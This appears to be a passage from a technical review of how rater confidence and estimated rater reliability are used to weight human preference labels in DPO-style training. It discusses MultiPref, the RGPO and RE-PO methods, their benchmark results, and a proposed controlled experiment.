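| Random guess | 293 | 0.7% |

These raters disagreed far more often than their confidence would suggest. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting "tie" as a label. Suppose experts made all 1,712 judgements in the bottom two rows, each on a different pair. Those judgements would cover only 16% of the pairs. So in at least two-thirds of the experts' disagreements, both of them were fairly or absolutely confident. (This assumes that the confidence reports and the labels belong to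 the same question, since raters answered several.)

No published analysis seems to test whether a MultiPref rater's confidence predicts agreement with the others. The closest evidence is *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), in which people judged whether a statement follows from a text or a picture and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence was highest when everyone chose the same label and lower, but still fairly high, when they split. If MultiPref's raters behave similarly, their confidence partly predicts agreement, but most of their disputes are between people who feel sure.

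Expert status doesn't seem to bring much agreement either. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. They make up 55% of the pairs on which the experts agreed, so the crowd workers often disagreed with each other even when the experts didn't. Jha found that the experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these 2,885 pairs, and that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Nobody has checked which group was right, so we can't tell from these figures whether experts deserve more weight.

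Jha also compared the groups' majority labels on pairs from closely matched models and pairs from models of very different quality. The labels differed about half the time in both cases. The Bradley–Terry model predicts less disagreement when one answer is clearly better, but this is only a weak test of that prediction because a better model doesn't give the better answer to every prompt.

Careless clicking explains little of the disagreement. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined comparisons in which one answer scored better on at least one of the separate qualities and worse on none. Raters chose the other answer overall only 0.6% of the time when the scores were their own, but 28.8% of the time when the scores were the average of the other raters'. The gap was similar with a single other rater's scores, so averaging did not cause it. Raters were therefore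 consistent with themselves but judged the answers' qualities differently from one another. Some of that consistency may come from people who choose a winner first and then mark it better on everything.

### How RGPO weights a pair

Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), uses the raters' identities but not their stated confidence. It has five steps:

1. Record each helpfulness judgement as "A", "B" or "tie".
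2. Run the Dawid–Skene algorithm to estimate each rater's error table and the probability of each label for each pair.
3. Give every pair its most probable label, and drop the pairs whose label is "tie".
4. Score each rater's reliability as the average of three estimated chances: that they say "A" when A is better, "B" when B is better, and "tie" when neither is.
5. Multiply each remaining pair's term in the DPO loss by a weight that rises with agreement among reliable raters.

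For the last step, the method ignores raters who said "tie" and adds up the reliability scores of the others. If P is the share of that total held by raters who chose A, then

agreement = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

weight = (1 + tanh(agreement)) / 2

Agreement is 1 when everyone chose the same answer and 0 when the two sides hold equal shares. The function tanh rises from 0 to 0.76 over that range. The table applies the formulas to imaginary raters.

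| Votes | Reliability scores | P | Agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | any | 100% | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | majority 0.7, dissenter 0.4 | 84% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 3 to 1 | all equal | 75% | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 3 to 1 | majority 0.6, dissenter 0.8 | 69% | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2 to 2 | all equal | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

The weight depends more on how the votes split than on the raters' reliability. A pair with a unanimous vote gets 0.88 whether the raters are good or bad, and so does a pair with two votes for A and two ties. The weight therefore mostly measures agreement about the pair, and agreement was also the only signal that clearly helped ResponseRank.

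The reliability score also has problems. A rater who always picks the better answer but never says "tie" can score at most 0.67, because one of the three chances is zero. The average score on MultiPref was 0.646, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues traced most scores below 0.4 to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Few raters in this dataset had long histories, and when Pan and colleagues wanted to learn individual raters' priorities, only 80 people had at least 50 earlier labels to learn from and 10 later ones to test on.

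### The comparison with a confidence filter

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, in three ways. The first used plain DPO on labels that gave every rater equal weight. The second did the same after removing the 1,712 judgements marked "not confident" or "random guess". The third used RGPO.

They scored the trained models on two benchmarks that use another language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday instructions, and the judge compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests from users of a public chatbot site, and the judge compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4.

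| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 31.61 | 30.28 | 36.90 |
| Plain DPO | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| DPO with confidence filter | 38.67 | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| RGPO | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |

RGPO did best on all three measures, beating the confidence filter by 1.4 to 2.2 points. The filter beat plain DPO on two measures and did worse on the third. This is the most direct published comparison of confidence and reliability on the same preference data, but it used confidence in a much more limited way than reliability.

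The filter removed 4% of the judgements, so at least 84% of the pairs kept all four votes. RGPO dropped 3,037 pairs as ties, compared with 1,284 under equal weighting. The extra 1,753 pairs contain about 7,000 judgements, four times as many as the filter removed. RGPO could also change which answer counted as the winner, and it weighted the remaining pairs. Huang and colleagues present RGPO's 19% shorter training time as a further advantage, but the number of pairs also fell by 19%.

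The filter also treated the 69% of judgements marked "absolutely confident" the same as the 27% marked "fairly confident", although this is the scale's main distinction. Suppose judgements at the higher level are right 80% of the time and those at the lower level 65%. The log-odds rule would give them weights of 1.39 and 0.62, so one absolutely confident rater would outvote two fairly confident ones. This experiment didn't weight judgements by confidence, so it doesn't show whether doing so would work poorly on MultiPref.

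### Which part of RGPO helped

Huang and colleagues also tested RGPO's two parts separately. They then varied λ, which divides the agreement score before it enters the last formula. A larger λ makes the weights more equal. The last row below averages their results for six values of λ from 0.5 to 3.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
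| Plain DPO | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| RGPO's weights without its labels | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| RGPO's labels without its weights | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Full RGPO (λ = 1) | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |
| Full RGPO, average over λ | 39.97 | 37.40 | 45.33 |

The weights alone did no better than plain DPO. The labels alone provided half or more of the full method's gain on each measure. But the label step both drops doubtful pairs and can reverse the winner in others. A version that used equal weighting and dropped the same number of closely split pairs would show whether estimating raters' reliability was necessary.

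Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The weights range from 0.50 to 0.69 when λ is 2.5 and from 0.50 to 0.66 when λ is 3. Such similar weights should train almost identical models, yet the length-controlled win rates were 36.40 and 39.08. That gap is about as large as RGPO's advantage over plain DPO on this measure. Huang and colleagues report statistically significant gains for RGPO over DPO on both this measure and Arena-Hard, but they used a single random seed, so their tests can't account for differences between training runs.

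The average over λ is a fairer estimate, because λ = 1 happened to give the best Arena-Hard score of the six. On average, RGPO beat the confidence filter by 1.3 points on both AlpacaEval measures and by 0.1 on Arena-Hard. Huang and colleagues also tested a variant that used the agreement score itself as the weight, so an evenly split pair had zero weight. It scored 39.06 and 35.54 on AlpacaEval 2, no better than plain DPO.

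The full method seems to help a little. Huang and colleagues tested it with two language models, three versions of the loss and two datasets, and it raised the score in 32 of 36 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because every run on a dataset used the same new labels, but chance variation in training is unlikely to produce such consistent gains.

### The same method without real identities

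The results on the second dataset, HelpSteer2, cast doubt on the explanation for RGPO's gains. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each judgement, so Huang and colleagues treated all judgements in the same position in the list as coming from one person. That gave them six "raters", whereas about 1,000 people worked on the dataset, according to Zhang and colleagues.

A reliability score for a position in a list averages over a large and changing group of people. The six scores still ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the positions capture real differences in behaviour. The scores may instead differ because the positions cover different pairs. Some pairs received more ratings than others, so the later positions include only the pairs that more people rated, which may have been unusual.

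RGPO nevertheless raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 28.78 to 31.82 with DPO, a slightly larger gain than on MultiPref. Since the method could not have identified good and bad individual raters, the gain again most likely came from removing doubtful pairs, as the share labelled "tie" rose from 12% to 32%. Plain DPO on HelpSteer2 had also left Llama worse than it was before any preference training, so there was more lost performance to recover.

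### RE-PO: using the language model to judge the raters

Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO), from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, takes a different approach to the same data. It keeps every judgement separate and assumes, as Crowd-BT does, that a rater sometimes reports the opposite of the right preference. The language model in training supplies the second opinion. If the model currently gives the rater's choice a probability p, and the rater's estimated reliability is η, then the chance that the label is right is

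w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

For a rater whose reliability η is 0.9, w is 90% when the model gives the rater's label a probability p of 50%, and 32% when p is 5%. Training treats the label as right with probability w and wrong with probability 1 − w. After each batch of data, η moves a tenth of the way toward the average w of the rater's labels in that batch.

On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7 to 41.1 and Mistral-7B's from 28.8 to 31.8. The gains were similar with a different judge model, at 4.1 and 2.7 points. These gains are larger than RGPO's gain with DPO, but the two teams used different training settings, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

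Here too, separate estimates for each rater may not be the reason for the gain. Cao and colleagues also ran RE-PO on data that didn't identify the raters, using one shared reliability for every label. It still improved Llama by 3.3 points and Mistral by 7.0. Much of Mistral's gain depended on the reliability assumed at the start. Mistral reached 35.5 with a starting value of 0.9, but only about 31 with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, compared with 28.5 for plain DPO. The researchers would need to run RE-PO on MultiPref with a single shared reliability as well before they could credit the gain there to knowing who the raters were.

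The estimates for MultiPref's 227 raters also depend on the starting value. Most ended near 1, with a tail of lower estimates, and a higher starting value moved the main group closer to 1. Cao and colleagues emphasize that the tail appeared with every starting value they tried. They also prove that the estimates approach the true reliabilities from any starting value, but only if the language model already predicts the right preferences perfectly and training uses all the data at once. In practice, the starting value still accounts for 35% of a rater's estimate after ten batches that include that rater's labels.

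As a result, the two methods can treat a rater with few labels in opposite ways. RE-PO leaves the rater near its starting value of 0.9, so their judgements count almost fully, while RGPO may score the same person below 0.4. RE-PO is closer to the usual practice of moving uncertain estimates toward the average, although 0.9 is an assumed value rather than a measured average.

Cao and colleagues checked their estimates against known reliabilities. They took GPT-4o's preferences as correct, reversed some labels at random, and found that RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true error rates. But random reversals are the easiest kind of error for such a method to detect. On MultiPref, a rater may get a low RE-PO score only because their taste differs from the language model's, or a low RGPO score because it differs from the other raters'.

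### What a win rate leaves open

Both teams measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers. This win rate is close to what developers want to know, but it doesn't show whether the training labels became more accurate. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. If the judges behind AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard share this tendency, a method that moves the labels toward crowd workers' preferences could raise the win rate without making the answers more correct. Jha's judges were smaller than those these benchmarks normally use, so the size of the problem is unknown.

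Reward models trained on MultiPref would provide more direct evidence, but the ones Kaufmann and colleagues tested used neither the raters' stated confidence nor any estimate of their individual reliability.

### A fair test

A fair experiment would train reward models on the same MultiPref pairs with the same loss, and change only the estimated chance p that each judgement is right. The log-odds rule turns the four judgements on a pair into one probability, P, that A is better, with a "tie" adding nothing to either side. The loss is then

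loss = −P × log σ(lead of A) − (1 − P) × log σ(lead of B)

where the lead of A is A's score minus B's, and the lead of B is the reverse. No version drops any pairs, so a doubtful pair simply has a P near 50%.

| Version | What p depends on | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | nothing | 1 |
| Confidence | the stated level | 4 |
| Reliability | the rater | 227 |
| Both | the rater and the stated level | 230 |

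The last version calculates the log-odds of p by adding a term for the rater and a term for the confidence level. Suppose three fairly confident raters choose A and an absolutely confident one chooses B. If p is 70% for all four raters, P is 84%. If p is 65% for the fairly confident raters and 80% for the absolutely confident one, as in the earlier figures, P is 62%.

The values of p should come from pairs whose answers somebody has checked independently, such as questions about facts, mathematics or code. Ai2 wouldn't need to hire the raters again, because experts could check a sample of the existing pairs. Twenty checked judgements per rater would total 4,540, from at least 1,135 pairs, although some raters have too few labels to reach twenty. At MultiPref's usual rates, the sample would include about 150 judgements marked "not confident" and 30 marked "random guess". That is enough to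 estimate p fairly well for each of the four confidence levels, but each rater's own estimate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points and would need moving toward the average. Confidence therefore has a practical advantage that the existing comparison didn't test, because all the raters' data can be combined to estimate only four values.

A fifth version could estimate reliability from agreement alone, as RGPO does. If it did much worse than the version based on checked answers, a likely reason would be mistakes that many raters share.

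The researchers should score the reward models on a different set of checked pairs. If two models disagree about which response is better on 10% of those pairs, a test needs about 2,000 pairs in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. Pairs that differ only in style need a separate score, such as how well the model predicts the choices of new raters.

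Each version also needs several training runs, since the score from a single run can be off by two or three points. Two controls would test whether a gain depends on which judgements get which weights. One shuffles each rater's confidence reports among that rater's judgements, and the other shuffles the reliability estimates among the raters. If a reward model does just as well with the shuffled values, the gain came from softer targets and not from giving more weight to more trustworthy judgements.
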